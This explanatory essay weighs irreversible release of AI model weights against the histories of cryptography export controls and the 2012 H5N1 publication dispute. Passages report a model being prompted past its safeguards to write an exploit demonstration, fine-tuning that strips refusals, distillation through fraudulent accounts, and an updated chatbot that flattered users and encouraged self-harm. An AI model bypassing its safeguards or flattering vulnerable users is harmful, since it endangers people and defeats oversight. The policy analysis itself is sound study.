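# Releasing information that cannot be recalled: what cryptography, pathogen research and software vulnerabilities teach about model weights

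## What it means that a release cannot be undone

A release is irreversible when others can copy what was published and the publisher has no way of getting the copies back. People in several fields have had to decide whether to make such releases. Cryptographers argued with governments over publishing strong ciphers, virologists argued among themselves over experiments on a dangerous flu virus, and software-security researchers still argue with vendors over unfixed flaws. AI developers now face the same kind of decision about their model weights.

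### Weights, and who can reach them

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, a program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights until the results are good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input, so the file holds what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

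Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own or rented computers without permission, study its internals, pass it on, and change it. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on new examples. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, while somebody else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing to help with malware. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that this happens even with harmless, commonly used datasets. They add that the biggest models take so much hardware and skill to run and retrain that the added misuse risk comes mostly from well-resourced groups.

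An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A closed model is one that users reach only through its developer's servers, usually in a chat application or through an API (a channel by which other programs send requests). Some closed models are never offered outside the company, and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model remotely without giving them the weights. Most open releases include little besides the weights, though people often call these models "open source". As Özcan and colleagues explain, nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data, which developers tend to keep private.

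The step that counts in a release decision is making the weights downloadable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line there because this step changes what the developer can still do.

### The levers a developer loses

With a closed model, a developer has several ways to respond when something goes wrong. With an open-weight model it loses nearly all of them:

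- Monitoring. The developer of a closed model can look through its traffic for signs of abuse, and can ask customers who they are. Once people run the model on their own machines there is no traffic to look at, and it becomes hard to trace a particular misuse back to anyone.
- Bans. A company can close an abuser's account. The nearest substitute for open weights is a licence, and licences are weak: Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models, which did not prevent their alleged use for Chinese military purposes.
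- Updated safeguards. Many protections sit outside the model, for example classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. A developer can publish these alongside the weights, but a user can simply leave them switched off. The same goes for repairs to the model itself, which downstream users may or may not install.
- Withdrawal. The developer of a closed model can put back an older version or turn the service off.

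*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last of these with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face came to exceed three million a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

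A fuller demonstration began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the model. The order reached the company at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, it switched the model off for every customer. It then trained a new classifier, which according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary programming work. The company restored access on July 1.

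So these controls take effect when someone uses them. It is less clear how much they improved safety in this case, because Anthropic also found that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

### The asymmetry, stated exactly

A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but nobody can close a model once it is open. Tse and colleagues treat this as one of the defining features of the problem. Suppose a developer can decide today and again in six months. If it keeps the model closed today, it can still choose in six months whether to release it, a choice it loses if it releases the model now.

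This asymmetry does not settle whether releasing or waiting is better. Being able to decide later is useful only if the developer might learn something in those six months that would change its mind. Waiting also causes a permanent loss, because people who would have used the model go without it for half a year. And the asymmetry applies only to the particular weights released, so a developer that regrets releasing one model can still keep the next one closed.

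### Recall, repair and revision

"It can't be undone" can mean three different things, and people confuse them. It can mean that nobody can recall the copies, or that nobody can repair any harm the release causes. It can also mean that nobody can revise the decision, because no later action could return events to roughly the course they would have taken without the release while copies remain in circulation.

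Recall fails for everything discussed here. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy still has it. The differences lie in repair and revision:

| What someone releases | Can anyone repair the harm? | Can anyone revise the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A strong cipher | No: messages that the police could not read in time stay unread in time | Barely: a state can discourage the cipher's use, but people who want it have it |
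| A paper on making a virus spread more easily | No: deaths in an outbreak are final | Barely: vaccines may blunt the result, but the method goes on working |
| An exploit (code that uses a software flaw) | Partly: owners can rebuild their machines, but stolen data stays stolen | Mostly: once users install a fix, the code does little |
| A set of model weights | It depends on the use: a bank can refund a fraud, nobody can refund an epidemic | Only for later models: the released file keeps all its abilities |

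The last three rows differ in how long the released information stays dangerous. An exploit targets one flaw and loses most of its force once that flaw is fixed, though machines that nobody updates remain exposed. A method for altering a pathogen can stay dangerous for longer, because people cannot be protected from it overnight.

Released model weights quickly lose value relative to newer models, and few businesses want last year's model, but the file will compute the same things in ten years as it does today. Whether an old model remains dangerous depends on what a misuser wants to do with it. If the misuser is competing with defenders who are also improving, for example by looking for flaws in software that newer models have already searched, the old model probably becomes harmless. But it stays as useful to an attacker as it was on the day of release if the target doesn't change, as is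 the case in much of biology. It may even become more useful, because others can fine-tune it to add abilities that the developer never tested.

A release can also cause harm outside the country where the decision was made. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls managing open-weight misuse a shared international interest because the risks, like the model files, easily cross borders.

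### Closed is not fully reversible either

The comparison so far has left out the risk that someone steals a closed model's weights or leaks them, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and some of the remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years. A theft could also be worse than a release in some ways, because closed models are on average more capable than open ones and the thief would get the weights without the preparation that a careful developer makes before publishing.

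In July 2026 more than 200 organisations that favour openness, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. That is true, but releasing the weights gives them to everyone, whereas a theft may never happen. If it does, it gives the weights first to one group, which may well have reasons to keep them to itself.

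A developer can also copy a model's capabilities without stealing its weights, by training a weaker model on its outputs. This method, called distillation, is common and mostly legitimate. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, with MiniMax accounting for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

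Anthropic made the attribution itself and has a commercial interest in it. US agencies have since made similar accusations in an advisory covering six firms, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China rejects the accusations as an attack on its development, the broadcaster KEYT reports.

Someone who distills a closed model, by training another model on its answers, gets some of its abilities but not its weights. They also have to pay for the training and may lose their accounts before they finish. Still, a developer that shuts down a closed model cannot take back the answers it has already given, and the longer the public has used the model, the more of its abilities may already exist elsewhere. Keeping a model closed preserves the option to decide later whether to release it, but that option loses value over time.

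### What open weights are good for

The clearest benefit of releasing weights is to research. Some work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes, is impossible without them. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, let outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its model and attack the model with the tools real adversaries would use.

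A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines also gains privacy, because it sends its records to nobody, and it can work without an internet connection. Users can adapt the model to a minority language or a narrow professional task that its developer would never have addressed. In countries where nobody can afford to train a large model, people can build on an existing one.

Microsoft and its co-signatories argue mainly that open-weight models help competition. They say start-ups and universities get a capable model without paying frontier prices for every task, and customers can avoid depending on a single supplier. Many of the signatories sell computing, hosting or applications, so they gain when models are cheap. That is a reason to read the letter as advocacy, but not to think it wrong. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models,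 and infer a benefit from research on open-source software and open science.

The most disputed claim on the signatories' list is that open models help defenders, who need tools as good as the attackers'. Zhang objects that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to guard them all, and cites early polling in which experts lean towards an advantage for offence, at least in the short term.

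The last benefit of releasing weights is that nobody can withdraw access. For nearly three weeks in June 2026, an order aimed at some Fable 5 customers left all of them without the model. Anyone running downloaded weights would have kept working. The same permanence makes a release dangerous, so a developer cannot offer this benefit without the risk.

Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks depends on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese model developer Z.AI, cite that judgement without mentioning that it is limited to such models. Whether a frontier model is capable enough to be dangerous is the main question in deciding whether to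 release it.

### The order of the decision

Cryptography, pathogen research and software security supply the longest records of how such decisions turned out. For a particular set of frontier weights, the decision then breaks into six steps, in an order where each answer affects the ones after it:

1. Estimate how soon others will have the same capability, because withholding the weights buys at most that much time.
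2. Test the worst that a skilled adversary could do with the weights, and reduce it while the developer still holds the only copy.
3. Widen access in stages, if there is something to learn from each stage.
4. Choose a rule for releasing or delaying under the uncertainty that remains.
5. Settle who has to agree, since one developer's restraint achieves little if another releases an equivalent model.
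6. Prepare what anyone can still do after the weights are out.

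## Cryptography: review before publication and control of exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, governments did almost all the work on encryption. In the United States, this work was done mainly by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. When university researchers began to publish on encryption, the US government tried a series of procedures to slow the spread of encryption, and it had abandoned most of them by 2000.

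### What the researchers had found

In ordinary encryption the sender and receiver use the same key, so they first have to share it in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper is listening.

The strangers openly choose a prime number p and a base g. One of them picks a secret number a, divides gᵃ by p and sends the remainder. The other does the same with a secret number b. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret number, divides by p and takes the remainder. Both get the same result, which becomes the key. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, they send each other 8 and 19 and both get 2. An eavesdropper has to work back from 8 or 19 to a secret number, which is easy here but infeasible when p has many hundreds of digits.

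In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed with RSA. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient can decrypt it. To break RSA, an attacker has to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Both inventions are called public-key methods.

The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified, according to a *Stanford Magazine* article that drew on a declassified NSA history (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

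### A warning letter

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association, to warn that publishing research on encryption might be a crime because US export rules treated encryption as a munition. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium with more of them. Reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on personal initiative.

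Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was probably legal and that the university would defend him, but that he could still go to jail if convicted. At the symposium that October, Hellman presented the work of two graduate students while they stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

Secrecy orders also failed. The Patent Office used a 1951 law to forbid George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, from disclosing an encryption device he had invented. The penalty for disclosure was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office sent a similar order to three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler. It lifted both orders before the end of 1978, after public protests.

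The NSA also commented on cryptography proposals that researchers sent to the National Science Foundation. It could therefore object to research before it was done, but only if it recognised from the proposal that the work mattered. It approved a proposal from Rivest, who later used the money to develop RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the agency, in its own history, complained that the proposal's wording was too general for anyone to have spotted the threat.

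### Voluntary review before publication

Inman tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, like the one on nuclear secrets, but it had no chance in Congress. That left voluntary cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a trial of this procedure:

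1. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any change, cut or delay it wants.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal decide for themselves whether to comply.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls.

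By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers for review. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein attributes this success partly to unusual conditions. The field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, problem papers were rare, and the reviewing agency understood the work. Even so, the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. This is a fair worry about any voluntary system, because an author with a breakthrough has the most to lose from a delay. The arrangement lasted about ten years. Inman later said it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

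### The 40-bit limit

The government had more power over companies than over professors, because companies needed its permission to sell abroad. From 1992 it let them export mass-market software under lighter rules if the encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits and any public-key part used numbers of at most 512 bits. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and described it as most likely a political compromise.

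Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a patient attacker to try them all. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, used this method to find the key to a recorded order from the online shop run by Netscape, which made the leading web browser. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, and covered slightly more than half the keys. Another team had found the same key about two hours earlier. Someone who forwarded the announcement, *SSL challenge -- broken*, to a security mailing list added that the bank Wells Fargo had just begun letting customers manage accounts through Netscape.

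In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate also broke a 40-bit key, using a single $83,000 computer that tested 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, testing every 40-bit key takes 15 days. Testing every 56-bit key, the length used in DES, the US government's own civilian encryption standard, would have taken the same computer about 2,750 years.

The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted domestic use. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in shops, but most Americans downloaded the weak version because that was easier. Microsoft shipped a new version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module that many users would not replace, although they could. The National Research Council also heard from a multinational whose support office in China had been broken into. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it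 harder for the multinational to install encryption there because the office belonged to a Chinese company.

### A program printed as a book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people far stronger encryption than the later export limit allowed. Copies spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition without a licence, and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

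By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a printed book. The government did not try to stop printed books from leaving the country, so people could lawfully export the code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein wrote a cipher called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, the department told him he needed a licence for the code, for a description of it in English and for an academic paper about it. It later dropped the claim about the paper. This was the compulsory review that Davida had feared, but imposed through the export rules. Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the district court.

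In December 1996, with the case under way, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Department of Commerce. The new rules let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. People still needed a licence to publish encryption source code online but not to print it, though the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

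In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. It found the requirement unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion and the procedure lacked safeguards. No time limit applied once officials referred an application to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

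The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the strings of 0s and 1s that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge thought people mostly export source code to encrypt messages and only occasionally to discuss ideas.

People who say that a court struck down the encryption controls because code is speech usually mean this opinion. It has no force as precedent, because on September 30, 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, in an order also published as *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing could take place, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court (Brausch, 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). The case ended in 2003 without a ruling on whether the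 new rules were constitutional. The judge relied on the government's assurances that it would leave Bernstein alone, according to his account in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003).

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for the same chapter in electronic form if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules. It said that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule reduces it. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the amended rules.

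Those amendments, of January 2000, effectively ended the dispute. They allowed the Department of Commerce to exempt publicly available source code from licensing, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after one technical review.

Neither case settles whether model weights count as speech. Both courts relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read. Nobody writes weights by hand or reads them to learn an idea, so they look more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit gave no opinion. The question became practical in June 2026, when the order against Fable 5 took the form of an export-licence requirement (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

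### The government's case

Publishing cryptography research could deprive the government of valuable intelligence. In the Second World War the Allies read almost all Axis radio messages, including German submarines' position reports. Brookings' *Deciphering the Cryptography Debate* credits this with helping to win the battle for the North Atlantic shipping lanes. Such intelligence lasts only while the other side believes its ciphers are safe. One published paper might lead a foreign government to replace a cipher that the NSA had been reading for years.

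Publishing new theory could also expose America's own codes and shorten the useful life of its encoding equipment, old and new. In the early 1980s the government still used some machines designed soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on equipment meant to last through 2030.

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept communications would decline whatever they did. They wanted to delay the decline and monitor what companies were building. The controls could therefore be worthwhile even if strong encryption was bound to spread, provided the delay was useful and the drawbacks were tolerable.

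The committee found that they had bought some. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, the rules clearly limited their sales of encryption abroad, and few foreign companies offered encryption built into ordinary software. But it could not say how much of the delay came from the rules. Few Americans used encryption either, though they were free to, which suggests that many people simply did not care about it. (The comparison is imperfect, because the export rules had weakened American products too.)

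The National Research Council's committee had 16 members, 13 of them with security clearances, and the cleared members concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the secret details. The committee recommended making 56-bit DES products easy to export and keeping some controls to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. It thought that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge over the long run.

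### How much time secrecy bought

The effect of secrecy on the spread of knowledge is unusually easy to measure for public-key cryptography, because GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, discovered the methods first and kept them secret. James Ellis showed there in January 1970 that such a method was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised what is essentially RSA in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie–Hellman key exchange in 1974. GCHQ did not disclose any of this until 1997.

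GCHQ's lead over the open researchers was about six years for the basic idea, less than four for RSA and about two for the key exchange. The Americans had no access to GCHQ's work and needed no unusual equipment. GCHQ kept its work secret for more than two decades, but the same methods were public for most of that time.

For products, the usual test was foreign availability, meaning whether foreigners could already get an equivalent from a supplier outside the United States. If they could, refusing permission to export cost an American company a sale without protecting anything. The law required the Department of Commerce to consider this for most goods, but the State Department could ignore it. When control of encryption exports moved to Commerce in 1996, the new rules left out the usual exception for software already available abroad.

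Critics of the controls counted the available encryption products. By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had identified 1,181 worldwide, including American ones. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers.

Such counts show that the ingredients were widely available, but not that foreigners could get a good substitute for the American product they wanted. The company behind the 1996 count had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products. The National Research Council looked through brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found a British one that accepted a single character as a key. The council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better, but most customers wanted encryption inside the word processor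 or browser they already used, and foreign companies seldom offered that. A foreign-availability test therefore has to assess what a particular user could do with the alternatives, because the number of alternatives is a poor guide to that.

### Weak keys that outlived the rules

Companies could export strong encryption after 2000, but they had already built the weak kind into web servers and browsers. Many servers kept accepting "export-grade" connections so that old software could still reach them. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited this.

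In the FREAK attack, an attacker who controls part of the network between a user and a website changes the browser's opening message to make it appear to ask for export-grade RSA. The server answers with a 512-bit key, and a browser with a certain bug accepts it. The attacker then factors the 512-bit number, which by 2015 took several hours and about $100 of rented computing, and can read or alter the traffic. When the flaw became public, about 37% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

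Logjam likewise reduced the Diffie–Hellman exchange to export-grade strength. The attack required no browser bug other than accepting short primes. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime, so an attacker could do the slow part of the calculation once for that prime and then break individual connections in minutes. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

The government had repealed the main restrictions 15 years earlier, but software that companies had written to comply with them was still in use. So a control can also be hard to reverse, at least if it puts a deliberately weakened product into wide use. Keeping something unpublished does not leave such products behind.

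### Which parts of the lesson apply to model weights

Trying to control encryption was largely futile in the long run, and people often conclude from this history that trying to control any information is futile. The failure to control encryption was a good outcome, but for reasons that only partly apply to model weights.

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. If a company encrypts its designs, having the same software does not help a thief read them. Inman eventually accepted this view. Decades later, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would have been interested in how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter.

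Open weights can protect their users' privacy in a similar way. But a model can also help its user attack other people, and being able to download the same weights does not by itself protect those people. They would first have to find their own weaknesses and fix them, if that is possible.

Rediscovering encryption also took few resources. A handful of academics reinvented GCHQ's methods with pencil and paper, and Bernstein's cipher fitted on four pages. Training a leading model costs far too much for a graduate student to reproduce withheld weights as Diffie and Hellman unknowingly reproduced GCHQ's results. Another large developer can, however, and training methods spread between companies much as cryptographic ideas did. Withholding weights may therefore keep a capability from small groups for as long as no well-funded developer releases an equivalent. Foreign availability is the right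 test here too, but it has to concern the particular dangerous task, because open models that cannot do that task don't make the capability available, however many there are.

The harm from encryption was gradual and diffuse. The NSA lost a source only when the people it was listening to adopted good encryption and used it correctly. Many did neither, which gave the agency years to adjust. Inman recalled that people adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less than he had feared. This is one official's memory, and the record is still largely secret, but he had no obvious reason to play down a danger he had once warned about.

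Much misuse of AI, including most fraud and spam, also consists of many small harms, and banks and mail providers can adapt as it grows. A model that could help somebody cause an epidemic would be different, because one competent user would be enough, however slowly everyone else adopted it.

The voluntary review of the 1980s may suit model weights better than it suited cryptography in the long run. Few organisations can train a frontier model, whereas the number of people writing about encryption soon became too large for the system to handle. But reviewers would have to test a model, while the NSA could judge a paper by reading it. Developers in other countries would also have to agree to take part.

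The National Research Council's distinction between products and knowledge also applies differently to model weights. In 1996 export controls still had some effect after strong encryption had appeared on the internet, because a free download was a poor substitute for a product that a large company had integrated and supported. Downloaded weights are the finished product, and hosting companies will run them for customers who lack the hardware. Controls on weights can therefore achieve more than encryption controls did if they are applied before release, but much less afterwards.

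## Pathogen research: whether to publish the H5N1 experiments

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people but often kills those it does infect. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, because it does not pass easily from person to person. In 2011 two laboratories made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people, and wrote papers explaining how. Officials found no workable way to restrict the two papers, even though they had identified them as a concern, which the NSA had worried it would fail to do with a dangerous cryptography paper.

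### A question that came after the work

The US government had wanted these experiments. In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked a panel to set priorities for avian flu research. The panel highlighted the need for experiments on how the virus might evolve, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. NIH later funded Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

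In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts that advises the US government, proposed a system for spotting dual-use research early. Dual-use research is work that could serve good or harmful ends. The government still had no effective system when Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*.

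The board first reviewed the papers in October 2011 and found that full publication would do more harm than good. It unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also urged the government to set up a secure way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, passed this advice to the authors and journals in December but could not compel them to follow it. Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a briefing for Congress, note that the department had already tried and failed once to sway a journal over a risky paper. Both journals voluntarily held the flu papers back. But their editors would not agree to cuts until the government explained how genuine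 researchers would get the missing parts, as Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported.

### From moratorium to publication

In January 2012 many leading flu researchers, including both teams, agreed to briefly pause work on transmissible H5N1 so that policymakers could discuss it. US agencies said they would observe the pause too, and it was still in force that July.

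In February the WHO convened a small group of public health and influenza experts. The group disagreed with the NSABB and recommended publishing both papers in full, along with a plan to explain to the public why the work mattered and how the laboratories had kept it safe. It also foresaw problems with sharing the details selectively. Under an international agreement on pandemic flu, countries that supply virus samples expect to share in the benefits of research on them, and a country that could not see the results might stop sending samples.

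At the end of February Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, announced that the government would ask the board to reconsider, according to The Scientist's *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*. The board met on March 29 and 30, with access to revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

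NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm soon, or unless the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought that Fouchier's altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so neither exception applied to his paper. The six dissenters read the same manuscript and thought the viruses probably were both. The disagreement was therefore largely about what his results meant, and much less about how to weigh science against security. One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, wrote to NIH that the review was flawed and had led to a flawed decision.

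The department accepted the new advice in April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government to send his manuscript abroad, because it treated the manuscript as controlled technology. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the government acted before he submitted his revised version because, once *Science* had it, the First Amendment would protect the journal's right to print it. Fouchier argued that basic research was exempt. The Dutch government eventually gave permission, and *Science* published the paper on June 22.

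### Why redaction failed

When the board recommended cuts in 2011, it expected people with a legitimate need to still get the full text. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said the government had led members to expect this. In March 2012 officials told them that "various legal and security impediments" had made such limited sharing impossible. The board could now choose only between publishing everything and withholding it from everyone, including the health officials the research was meant to help. Its change of mind is therefore weak evidence that the details were harmless.

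Export law was one of the impediments, because it made the papers harder to share with a few people than with everyone. It normally exempts the results of basic research, but only if researchers share them openly. The two teams lost the exemption when they agreed to limit distribution, and they could no longer speak freely to colleagues abroad. Even at the March meeting, foreign experts could read the manuscripts only under special licences from the American and Dutch governments, and on paper copies that they had to hand back.

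About five years earlier, the security scholar John Steinbruner and his collaborators had worked through a similar scenario and realised that the government would need a system for distributing such information. Nobody had built one, and officials could not set one up in three months.

Editors, board members and outside experts had certainly read versions of the papers by March, but that did not make redaction pointless. Officials could have named those readers, and most of them had good reason to be discreet. Leaks might have undone a redaction in time, but it failed at once because there was no lawful way to share the details.

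*Nature*'s editors decided that in future they would not consider cutting key details from a paper or limiting access to selected readers.

### Managed access, thirteen years later

*Science* has since tried what the government could not arrange in 2012, with a paper about companies that make DNA to order and screen each order for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that freely available AI software could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening programs often missed them. They worked with four DNA companies on patches that greatly improved detection.

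*Science* rejected their first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, The Tech (2025) reports. This was the conflict of 2012 again, since a description good enough for a scientist to check may be good enough for an attacker to follow. The authors, several of whom had worked on the problem with Microsoft, resolved it by handing the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, an independent biosecurity organisation. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement:

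1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving a name, an institution and the intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement, which includes a promise of non-disclosure, before receiving anything.

The scheme sorts the material into tiers by hazard. It allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides, and sets out how another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment funds the scheme indefinitely. *Science* had never used tiered access before.

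This supplies the mechanism that was missing in 2012, but for an easier case. The researchers themselves wanted the restrictions, and they had developed and deployed patches before they published, whereas nobody could have protected the world's population against a new flu beforehand.

Export controls also remain an obstacle. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that sharing unpublished biological information with a foreign national can require an export licence, even if that person works in the same American office. The Commerce Department requires no licence for many transfers to nationals of 43 countries, most of them Western allies. The State Department's stricter rules, which cover biological agents modified for military use, have no such general waiver. In 2012 many of the human H5N1 cases were in Indonesia, Egypt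 and Vietnam, none of which is among the 43. A body like IBBIS would have given Fouchier a place to deposit his methods, but it would still have needed permission to send them to some of the officials who could have used them most.

The committee also cannot retrieve a file from somebody who breaks the agreement. It can only limit how many people could leak the file and record who they are.

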